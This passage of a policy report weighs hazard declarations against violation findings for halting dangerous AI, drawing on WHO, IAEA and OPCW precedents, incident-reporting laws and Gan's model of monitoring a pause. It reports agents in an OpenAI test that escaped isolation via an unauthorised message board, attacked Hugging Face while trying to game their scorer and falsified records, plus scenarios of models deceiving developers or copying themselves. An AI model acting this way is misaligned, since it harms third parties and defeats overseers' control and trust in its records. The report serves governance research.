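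In other cases, outsiders may know more than the developer. Gomez and colleagues examined four linked incidents in a Russian influence campaign that used AI to produce fake news and tried to feed false stories into the training data of other AI models. Three of the four left no meaningful signal in any AI developer's systems. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors pieced the campaign together. A hazard body could collect such evidence without a developer's help once harm has begun, but the developer will still hold nearly all the evidence about a dangerous capability that nobody has used.

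Models may also behave differently in testing than in use, so a decision not to declare an emergency is less reliable than a declaration.

### Capabilities grow by degrees

Health officials can usually name the day a laboratory confirmed an outbreak, but AI capabilities tend to improve from one version to the next. Suppose a developer's models complete 20% of a set of research tasks in January, 35% in April and 50% in July. Everyone might agree that the trend is alarming, yet no single version obviously marks the start of an emergency. The WHO's committees have struggled to say when an outbreak became "extraordinary", even though they had case counts to work from.

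Scheduled tests can solve part of this problem. If governments agree in advance on a 50% limit, the July result becomes an event with a date, much as a blood test gives police a clear answer about a driver who has been getting drunker. The 50% limit is somewhat arbitrary, but so is any legal limit on something that increases gradually.

Several warning thresholds would be better than one. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, published a framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines". According to Zhang and colleagues, a developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protections and oversight before proceeding. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or release. A model crosses one of the red lines if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. An AI body that declared emergencies in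 this way could issue a lower-level warning when its experts were worried but divided.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI adds some advance notice. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Zhang and colleagues report that signatories should define at least one risk tier beyond current models' capabilities and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds their highest tier. Authorities could use those estimates to prepare before a test result forces them to decide.

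None of this works unless governments agree on where to set the yellow and red lines. Mengesha and colleagues note that disagreement about a threshold, or about whether someone has crossed it, can block joint action, as it has in climate negotiations. They also note that AI capabilities can emerge abruptly. If tests are too far apart, a model could pass both lines between them, and the yellow line would give no early warning.

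Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger that required only continuing harm in several countries would always be active. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal rise instead, as financial regulators do with fraud. A body that monitored AI research could similarly raise the alarm when AI's share of the work started to grow unusually fast. It would also need a fixed limit, since steady growth could reach a dangerous level without looking abnormal.

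### Advice will not stop a willing developer

The WHO can often rely on advice because governments already want to control the disease. An AI developer that wants to continue can ignore advice, so a halt has to be binding. The WHO model can still work if experts decide only whether the hazard exists, and a treaty specifies in advance what the parties must do once the experts declare it.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes something similar for cases where humans accidentally lose control of an AI system. He would have authorities prepare automatic "circuit breakers", like the rules that suspend trading when share prices fall too fast, and he thinks they could do so now with relatively little political difficulty. But he means interventions that can be reset quickly. Halting development for months would cost much more, and it would also stop companies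 whose systems were still under control.

Binding force would also make honest reporting less likely. The more a developer stands to lose from a declaration, the more reason it has to withhold its test results and the harder its government will lobby the experts. The likely effects of a declaration already influenced the WHO's Ebola committee in 2019, and experts whose finding would shut down the world's leading AI projects would be under much more pressure.

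### What should developers have to report?

A hazard body can do little if it hears about dangerous events too late. Gomez and colleagues have drafted criteria for deciding which AI incidents one country should not handle alone. An assessor takes an incident through eight questions in order:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Did an AI system help to cause the incident? | If clearly not, discard it |
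| 2. Is the system in scope? | The framework excludes no field |
| 3. Does the incident meet a condition for immediate escalation? | If yes, escalate |
| 4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? | If yes, judge them together |
| 5. Has it caused a recognised kind of harm, at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | If yes, escalate |
| 6. Does its spread across borders require an international response? | Escalate or issue an alert, depending on the spread |
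| 7. Has it done irreversible harm with consequences for other countries? | If yes, escalate |
| 8. Was it a near miss that could have been severe and could recur in other developers' systems or other countries? | If yes, issue an alert; otherwise discard it |

Escalation is a call for an international response, while an alert offers information or help. Neither one orders anybody to stop work.

The third question borrows from the health regulations' short list of diseases, such as smallpox, that states must always report. Gomez and colleagues propose three AI equivalents:

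- an AI system has given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- somebody has taken the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a system that could greatly increase the risk of misuse, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained;
- the developer can no longer confirm that it is able to correct a system or shut it down.

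In each case the assessor escalates the incident without waiting for proof of harm. For example, a company may discover that someone has copied its model's weights, but it cannot see what the thief does with them. Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that if reporting waits for confirmed harm, the chance to intervene may have passed.

### The gaps in California and Europe

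Existing law mostly applies after harm has occurred. SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them depend on harm. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

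California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives them 72 hours. Gomez and colleagues consider 15 days a long time for a danger that might spread as quickly as a cyberattack.

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. The Code of Practice covers stolen weights better, since developers are expected to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two. But neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 requires developers to report a near miss by itself. Under the Code, regulators may receive information about near misses as late as 60 days after the developer has resolved a related serious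 incident.

Both laws also judge incidents one at a time. In January 2026, people used Grok, the AI model on the social network X, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might rate 2 or 3 on their severity scale, while the whole pattern would reach 4 or 5. EU financial rules already require banks to add up related computer failures over six months, so lawmakers have a precedent for assessing related AI incidents together.

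Other thresholds are hard to test quickly. Before a developer can report an "infringement" of fundamental rights under the EU AI Act, somebody has to work out which laws apply and whether the incident broke them. A report of danger that should be quick then has to wait for a finding of violation. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable signs beforehand.

### One case through the flowchart

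In September 2025, attackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. The AI found weaknesses, wrote attack code and extracted data largely by itself, while people stepped in at key decisions. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign.

Gomez and colleagues apply their questions to the case. An AI system clearly helped cause the incident, and the system is in scope. No condition for immediate escalation applies, because nobody had stolen the weights or obtained help with a weapon of mass destruction, and Anthropic could still control its model. The incident did not form a pattern with any earlier one. However, the attack harmed infrastructure and privacy, and the harm reached level 4 because it compromised critical systems in several countries. The assessor therefore escalates the case at the fifth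 question.

The campaign qualified under the flowchart because the harm was already severe. If Anthropic had stopped the attackers before they got into any system, the case would probably have ended in an alert. The evidence was also a problem, because Anthropic developed the model, detected the attack, investigated it and published the account, and outside researchers could not verify the account's central claims.

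The result would be different for the developer in the opening example, whose model can do AI research but has not harmed anyone, escaped human control or been involved in a near miss. Even if an assessor accepted the test result as an incident, the answers would lead to "discard". This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use the framework to trigger a halt, though Gomez and colleagues designed it for a different purpose.

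Governments could fill the gap by adding a model's ability to do AI research unaided to the list for immediate escalation. Gomez and colleagues expect that list to need regular updates, and they reserve it for cases with little time to intervene, a high probability of severe and possibly irreversible harm if nobody acts, and no single actor who can see both the danger developing and the harm it causes. A model that could speed up the development of its successors might well leave little time to intervene. Experts would disagree about the probability of severe harm, so governments would have to settle that disagreement before changing the list.

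The framework needs more testing. Gomez and colleagues tried it on ten incidents, escalating five, issuing alerts for two and discarding three. Because they both wrote the criteria and scored the incidents, the exercise is better at exposing gaps than at showing that the criteria work. They discarded potentially the most severe incident, which concerned Israeli military targeting systems reportedly used in Gaza, because it was military, although their second question is supposed to exclude no field. That exclusion matters here because a halt on dangerous AI could hardly leave out military projects.

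### Protecting those who report

Developers are more likely to report an incident if the report cannot be used as a confession. Under the EU's Code of Practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as Zhang and colleagues note. This protects the act of reporting but does not by itself excuse what the developer did before the incident.

Under international civil aviation rules, accident investigators must aim only to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. Gomez and colleagues consider this principle essential to getting enough reports of near misses to learn from. But an airline that reports a near miss can usually keep flying, whereas a developer that reports a dangerous capability might have to stop using its most valuable model. Protection from blame does not make up for that loss. The developer might be more willing to report if the halt also applied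 to its competitors and the body kept the developer's technical secrets confidential.

Nuclear accidents provide another precedent. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government did not announce it publicly until two days later, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power station. Within five months governments had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to notify the IAEA of an accident whose radioactive effects could cross a border, however minor the accident is at home. Nobody has to establish fault first. But the duty to report comes with no promise of protection, and neighbouring countries could still demand compensation from a state that reports.

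The convention also covers a hazard that other countries can detect. A government cannot expect to hide a large release of radiation for long, so it gains little by staying silent, but detectors abroad would not pick up a dangerous AI capability. The test of cross-border effects would also need to change, because a model available worldwide could almost always meet it.

### The US–China incident channel

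The United States and China have started to set up their own warning system. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the proposal left out export controls on chips. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, described the system as a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

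Five days later, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed this the next day, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two countries also agreed to further talks on AI's risks and benefits, which Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* said were due by November. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit produced no formal AI agreement, so the channel appears to rest on the two governments' announcements.

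The channel could be very useful in an emergency that neither country wants. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. If those computers were in the other country, a quick call might be the best way to get them switched off. The caller would not have to accuse anyone, and neither government would have to wait for an international committee.

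A government would have much less reason to call its main rival about a model that did AI research as its developer intended. The sentences announcing the channel do not define "incident", so each side can decide whether such a model counts as one.

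## Can a violation finding stop a danger that breaks no rule?

Two governments that disagree about whether a model's abilities count as an "incident" may still agree on whether its developer broke a rule. This is the main attraction of the IAEA's model.

A treaty that allowed halts only for violations would let developers plan ahead. A company deciding whether to build a data centre could read the limits, design its training runs to stay within them, and expect officials not to halt its work. If a hazard declaration could halt that work at any time, the company might follow every rule and still lose its investment because a committee had changed its view of the danger.

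A developer can also rebut an accusation more easily than a forecast. If inspectors allege that a laboratory exceeded the computing limit, the laboratory can produce its records or show that the inspectors counted the same chips twice. It would struggle to disprove a prediction that its model's successors will become uncontrollable. This difference matters between rival countries because a government that wanted to slow a foreign competitor could probably find an alarming forecast more easily than evidence of a breach.

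The consequences of a violation finding also fall on the party responsible. If one company hides a training run, the treaty body can stop that company and let its honest competitors continue, which gives them a reason to stay honest. A halt on the whole field would stop the honest companies along with the violator.

These advantages are considerable when the danger comes from conduct that the drafters foresaw. They are much smaller when it doesn't.

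### Rules written before the capability exists

Nobody can violate a rule that does not yet exist. Suppose a treaty body learns in June that a model has a dangerous ability nobody had considered. It could adopt a rule in July that forbids further use of the model, and the developer would be in violation if it kept using the model. But the body would have adopted the rule because of the danger, so it would already have made a hazard finding, even if it did not call it one.

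Drafters can easily aim a rule at the wrong stage of development. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) focused on limits to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. They warned that governments might later have to control post-training, which refines the model, or inference, which means running it. A developer that made its models more capable at these later stages could comply fully with a limit on pre-training.

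A rule about what one model can do might also miss what many copies can do together. Suppose a treaty forbids models that can break into a well-defended computer network. Evaluators test a single AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction, and it fails to break in. The developer then runs a thousand copies that share their discoveries, and together they get into the network. Something similar happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

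A treaty could cover unforeseen dangers with a general duty to take adequate precautions. However, developers would no longer know exactly what the treaty required. The body would also have to judge how dangerous a system was before it could say which precautions were adequate, so it would face the same disagreements that make hazard declarations difficult.

### Counting material and measuring ability

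Nuclear inspectors can use a threshold measured in kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA sets it at about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount at which it can no longer rule out that a bomb could be made. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to up to 60% contains as much as 265 kilograms of uranium-235, a little over ten times that threshold.

Inspectors can also track nuclear material with simple bookkeeping. Whatever enters a plant has to leave it, remain inside or end up as waste. If the figures don't balance, inspectors can estimate how much is missing. Two competent laboratories should also get similar results from the same sample.

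The ability to do AI research has no agreed unit. A model's score depends on which problems the evaluators choose, how long they let it work and which tools they provide. A better tool could raise the score from 30% to 50%, and past a legal limit, without any change to the model itself. A developer can also copy a model almost for free, whereas a state that wants to double its plutonium has to produce more. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that the science of evaluations was at an early stage. They thought many important properties might remain hard to verify even if evaluators had secure access to the right model.

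Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to nuclear material. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips do and inspectors check the records. The centre must show that the time left unaccounted for is too short for a prohibited training run.

Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. Inspectors confirm what the chips did for 95% of that time, leaving 36,000 chip-hours unexplained. Training with 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the treaty draft by Scher and his co-authors, would take about 280,000 chip-hours at full speed. One month's gap is too small to hide such a run, but eight months of similar gaps would be enough.

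An inspector could base a violation finding on these figures, although the developer in the opening example would pass the inspection.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which independently evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises. They reported what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

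About 1,200 agents were found to have communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, although it had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they were looking for ways to trick the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

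Together, the agents reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Tests of single agents would therefore have underestimated the danger.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to an internal OpenAI system, which they are also using to exchange messages |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents causes an outage; OpenAI investigates, pauses some tests and replaces the system |
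| 7 July | OpenAI approves a restart of its experiments |
| 8 July | Agents establish a new message board |
| 11–12 July | Agents spread through Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly announces the incident |
| August | A group of state attorneys general writes to OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |
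| September | California announces a formal investigation and serves a subpoena |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. By its own account, agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. Yet the company says it realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. A body with the power to declare hazards could have acted sooner only if somebody had shown it the early signs and recognised what they meant.

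People recognised the danger quickly after the attack. OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" eight days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity, called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

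Establishing legal fault has taken much longer. The attorneys general wrote in August that OpenAI's inability or unwillingness to make its products safe posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm to our States". But City & State PA (2026) also quotes them saying only that the company "may have violated" the law. Working from the same public facts, they were much surer of the danger than of the violation.

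California opened a formal investigation in September, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The state sued 18 weeks after the attack ended, and a lawsuit only begins the process of establishing fault.

### What California has to prove

Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards, ignoring warning signs and breaking its own internal policies. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical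 and independent reports.

California's suit against OpenAI relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its law of public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains that the nuisance provisions concern interference with rights shared by a community or many people. Legislators wrote these laws long before AI agents existed, but the laws are general enough that California can sue without having predicted that agents would organise themselves on a message board. A court still has to decide what the laws required of a company in OpenAI's position.

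To recognise the danger, people needed to know that the agents had escaped their test environment and attacked another company. Establishing fault requires California to show what OpenAI knew, what it promised or whether its precautions were good enough. The outside investigators could not settle those questions because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards. They also could not query the unreleased model that ran about 95% of the agents involved. According to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, although a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

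The comparison is somewhat unfair to violation findings. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the August letter was an official hazard declaration, and no body had the power to issue a binding one. Experts asked to halt OpenAI's work would have wanted to know how likely another attack was and whether new safeguards would prevent it. Answering those questions would have taken longer than noticing the first attack.

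Even if California wins, AI development may not halt. The state wants a court to end the alleged unlawful practices and the nuisance. It also wants penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, restitution, and any profits from the violations. An order to end the nuisance could restrict how OpenAI trains or tests its models, but it would not bind the company's competitors. If Pusateri is right that they face the same challenge, the danger would remain.

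### Making evasion the violation

Treaty drafters could make evasion a violation, so that they would not have to predict every dangerous capability. A developer would breach the treaty if it refused an evaluation, hid a training run or left inspectors unable to verify what it had done. This standard comes from nuclear safeguards.

California's dispute with OpenAI suggests how much simpler a violation finding could be. The company told investigators about more than 80 times it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to the complaint described by Xinhua. Bonta says that OpenAI has refused to give full details and has answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. If a treaty required a complete list of such incidents within ten days, the body would need to decide only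 whether the list was complete and on time, and could consider later whether the attack was foreseeable.

Inspectors need a baseline to recognise evasion, because they cannot notice that 500 chips are missing unless they know how many a company had. Scher and Thiergart would start with declarations of where AI chips are, followed by visits to count them and cameras to detect their removal. They would also monitor the supply chain from the factories onwards, since a state could otherwise leave smuggled chips out of its first declaration.

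The declarations would have to include fairly small data centres. Developers can spread one training run over several sites, and Scher and Thiergart warn that facilities with perhaps 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run.

Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing. They could repeat a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trusted and check that the results matched. For capability evaluations, they would also have to confirm that the developer had given them the model it used, not a weaker copy. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers could help with all of this.

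Counting chips could begin at once if governments allowed access. Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the other methods needed years of research, although physical access could often substitute for missing technology. If a treaty were signed soon, its members could therefore punish a state for hiding a data centre, but they might struggle to prove that a declared one had run something forbidden.

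Even full access may not be enough. The OpenAI investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' activity, many so long that the investigators used AI to analyse them. They found errors in that analysis and could not rule out that the AI had misled them. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the records while testing ways to deceive the scorer, and most records were missing some activity. If a treaty treated every gap as evasion, a developer could be in breach because its own agents had tampered with the evidence. The body would need to ask whether the developer had taken reasonable care of its records, which would bring back some of the argument about fault.

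### Legitimate reasons for secrecy

A developer may have good reasons to keep inspectors out. Its training methods are valuable to competitors, its users expect privacy, and a list of its security weaknesses would help attackers. A government may also use the developer's data centre for intelligence work. If every refusal were a violation, the treaty would punish honest developers along with cheats, and governments could demand inspections mainly to learn a rival's secrets.

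One compromise, used in the OpenAI investigation, is to let the company remove confidential information from the published report and let the investigators state whether the removals affected their conclusions. OpenAI removed some details about how it had trained and used the unreleased model. The investigators said it had removed nothing else important, except where they noted otherwise. This arrangement protects secrets from the public but not from the inspectors, so it would reassure few governments if the inspectors came from a rival country.

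Some chips can run an evaluation in a protected area that accepts only code both sides have approved and reveals neither side's data to the other. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips could resist a well-resourced state.

The treaty could again follow nuclear safeguards and let a developer refuse one form of access if it promptly offered another that let inspectors answer the same question. For example, the developer could decline to hand over a model's weights but let inspectors test the model on the developer's computers. If it refused every workable method, the body could treat the refusal as evasion without having to guess what the developer was hiding.

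A rule against evasion makes developers more likely to be open, but it gives the treaty body no power to stop a danger that a developer has disclosed, as in the opening example.

### Stopping one developer while a rival continues

Halting a developer that does break a rule may also achieve little, because a compliant rival equally close to the same capability can still reach it lawfully.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers a way to estimate how much time a one-sided halt might gain. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through ideas that spread from the leader. In the simplest version of the model, the follower catches up with a halted leader after this many months:

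(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Here G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by picking up the leader's ideas. A follower that is close behind has little left to copy, so closing the last of the gap depends on its own research. In Gan's main example, which also allows research to accelerate, the leader's ideas supply 81% of the follower's initial progress. Once the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

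A halt on the leader alone could therefore gain about a year. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if the leader develops at full speed, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project's scenario. The chance rises to 80% if both countries race. A 12-month pause by the leader, spent on safety research, reduces it to 29%, but only if the first country to reach the most advanced level somehow ends the danger from the other. If the follower's programme remains dangerous until it finishes, the pause reduces the chance only from 99% to 94%.

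Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of the real risk. They still suggest that halting one party is much less useful if its rival can complete the same dangerous work.

### Why the time for a finding shrinks

Gan then supposes that both countries agree to pause. They stop making AI more capable but continue safety research and keep installing chips. Either could cheat by secretly resuming development. If the other finds out in time, it can restart its own programme before it loses its position.

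The time available shrinks even though neither country's AI improves. A follower that cheats in the second year of the pause starts from the same capability as one that cheats on the first day, but it has many more chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so the follower's research capacity doubles every year. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

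Whether the agreement lasts depends on what each country stands to gain. In Gan's main example, cooperation is worth 2.5 units to a country, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1.0. If a country is caught cheating in time, the result is an open race. If the chance of being caught is p, cheating is worth 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) on average. This is less than the value of cooperation when p is above about 32%, so monitoring can deter cheating even if it would probably miss any given breach.

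This deterrent effect favors the IAEA's model, but a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of success. Reducing that to 10% would require monitoring about six times as intensive, which would cost more than either country gains from the agreement.

To find how much monitoring deterrence requires, Gan assumes that findings arrive at random, averaging m per month. The chance of at least one in the w months available is 1 − e^(−mw). Setting this at 32% gives m = 0.383/w, so halving the available time doubles the monitoring needed. Monitoring costs each country 27m units, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 units it gains by cooperating instead of racing. The agreement is therefore worthwhile only if at least 6.89 months are available.

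| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings needed per month to deter cheating | Value of cooperation after monitoring costs (race = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The last month in which both countries would accept the agreement is month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents agreement from the start. If both countries also verify that they are doing the same safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and the limit moves to month 25.5. If computing power doubles every three months, the limit falls to month 10.9. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader but remains six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement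 would work at the original monitoring cost.

The dates depend heavily on values Gan chose for illustration. Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public, and leaves the security risk of revealing secrets to a rival out of the monitoring cost. Gan treats even a temporary loss of the lead as decisive, although in the main example the original leader still reaches the most advanced level first. The basic mechanism is more robust than the dates. It would also affect a pause that began with a hazard declaration, because somebody would still have to check that both countries were complying. A treaty that froze the number of chips as well as AI development could remove the mechanism in principle, but countries would have to give up growth in a large and profitable industry.

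A slow violation finding leaves less time to act. In Gan's main example, a two-month delay before a country can restart moves the last workable date from month 18.9 to month 10.9. A four-month delay, roughly the time between the Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit, would move it to before month six. The IAEA took more than three years after the first public disclosure to find Iran in noncompliance. Governments would probably not wait that long if their own intelligence services had already detected a breach.

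In the model, a violation finding doesn't stop the country that cheated. The other country restarts its own programme, and both are racing again. The threat of restarting deters cheating only if the other country would carry it out. When Gan uses the AI Futures Project's high estimates of catastrophe, the race is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, but at the original monitoring cost the agreement then works only until month 10.4.

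## How have other regimes declared man-made hazards without first naming a culprit?

Officials and scientists have sometimes established that people caused a danger before anyone established who was at fault, as with gas attacks in Syria and emissions of a banned chemical that damages the ozone layer. Food experts confirmed a famine in Gaza without ruling on legal responsibility, and American mine inspectors can order miners out of a mine without alleging a violation. These cases resemble AI more closely than most disease outbreaks do, because the dangers resulted from the decisions of people who often had reasons to deny them.

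### Chemical attacks in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Syria joined in 2013. Reports of gas attacks in Syria continued, and on 29 April 2014 the OPCW's Director-General announced a Fact-Finding Mission, which the Syrian government accepted. The mission determines whether anyone used toxic chemicals as a weapon. According to the OPCW, the mission's mandate does not include identifying the attacker.

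The convention did not require this limit. The International Peace Institute (2017) explains that under Article IX the OPCW can investigate whether a particular state used a chemical weapon. An investigation under Article X, which concerns help for states under attack, need not identify anyone. The Syrian government would probably have resisted a mission meant to accuse it, so it may have consented only because the mandate was narrower.

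The mission's experts interview casualties, witnesses and doctors, examine remains of munitions and collect samples. They split each sample between laboratories that work independently. By 2024 the mission had reported on 74 alleged attacks and concluded that somebody had used, or probably used, chemical weapons in 20 of them. The weapon was chlorine in 14 cases, sarin in three and mustard agent in three. The mission did not reach that conclusion in the other 54, which makes it harder to dismiss as confirming every accusation.

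Syria and its ally Russia still repeatedly denied that chemical attacks had taken place, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. They had good reason to dispute even a finding that named no culprit. Syria's rebels had no helicopters, so a finding that a chlorine cylinder had fallen from one would have left few suspects.

### The vetoes of 2017

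In August 2015 the UN Security Council created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, a separate body to identify the attackers. Russia supported it at the time, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*. Its mandate, reproduced in the Legal Tools Database, covered only incidents that the Fact-Finding Mission had determined involved or probably involved chemical weapons, so the investigators did not have to start by arguing about whether an attack had happened.

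They found Syria's armed forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Islamic State group responsible for attacks at Marea in 2015 and Um-Housh in 2016. In October 2017 they found the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun that April.

The Security Council had to renew the mechanism's mandate by 17 November 2017. It failed four times.

| Date in 2017 | Proposal | Votes for, against and abstaining | Result |
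|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | Extend for one year | 11–2–2 | Russian veto |
| 16 November | Extend for one year, with some changes (United States) | 11–2–2 | Russian veto |
| 16 November | Extend and require new methods (drafted by Russia, tabled by Bolivia) | 4–7–4 | Too few votes |
| 17 November | Extend for 30 days and ask for proposals on method (Japan) | 12–2–1 | Russian veto |

The October vote came two days before the Khan Shaykhun report was due. Russia argued that the Council should read the report before renewing the mandate of the people who wrote it. Britain replied that linking the mandate to the report was itself political, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. Both arguments have some merit, but an investigator is not very independent if its job depends on how governments receive its next report.

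Russia also complained that the investigators had not visited the sites of attacks and lacked a full chain of custody for their evidence. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions* records that China and Egypt also wanted better methods, including site visits. But Japan's short extension would have kept the investigators at work while officials drew up proposals to address such complaints. The American ambassador said the Japanese text was virtually the same as part of Russia's own draft, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017). Concerns about method alone can hardly explain why Russia vetoed the extension.

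The Fact-Finding Mission continued its work. It had caused less offence because it named nobody, but its legal basis probably mattered more to its survival. The mission rested on the Director-General's general authority, so no single government could end it by voting against a renewal.

### A new body to name the attackers

Governments that wanted the attackers identified then turned to the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, where every member has a vote but no veto. In June 2018 the conference adopted a British-led proposal by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) required its staff to identify the perpetrators in cases where the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons were used or probably used, and on which the joint mechanism had not reported.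 The resulting Investigation and Identification Team began work a year later.

In one case, investigators reported a chemical attack years before they named the attacker. On 1 October 2016, gas injured people near a cave hospital at Kafr Zeita, Syria. More than five years later, the OPCW (2022) announced the Fact-Finding Mission's conclusion that somebody had used an industrial chlorine cylinder as a weapon. In January 2026, the identification team reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinder, injuring 35 people the team could name and affecting dozens more. The OPCW (2026) based this conclusion on more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data from 13 samples.

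Even then, the team had not found Syria in breach of the convention, because its mandate is to establish facts and it leaves findings of noncompliance to the governments that run the OPCW. More than nine years had passed since the attack, so separating the questions had not produced a quick answer to the first. Much of the delay was due to the war and the old government's refusal to cooperate, so an AI body would not necessarily be as slow.

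The team's first report, in 2020, had more immediate consequences. It found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the village of Latamenah in 2017. In April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The organisation had never imposed this penalty on a member before, according to Newsday (2026).

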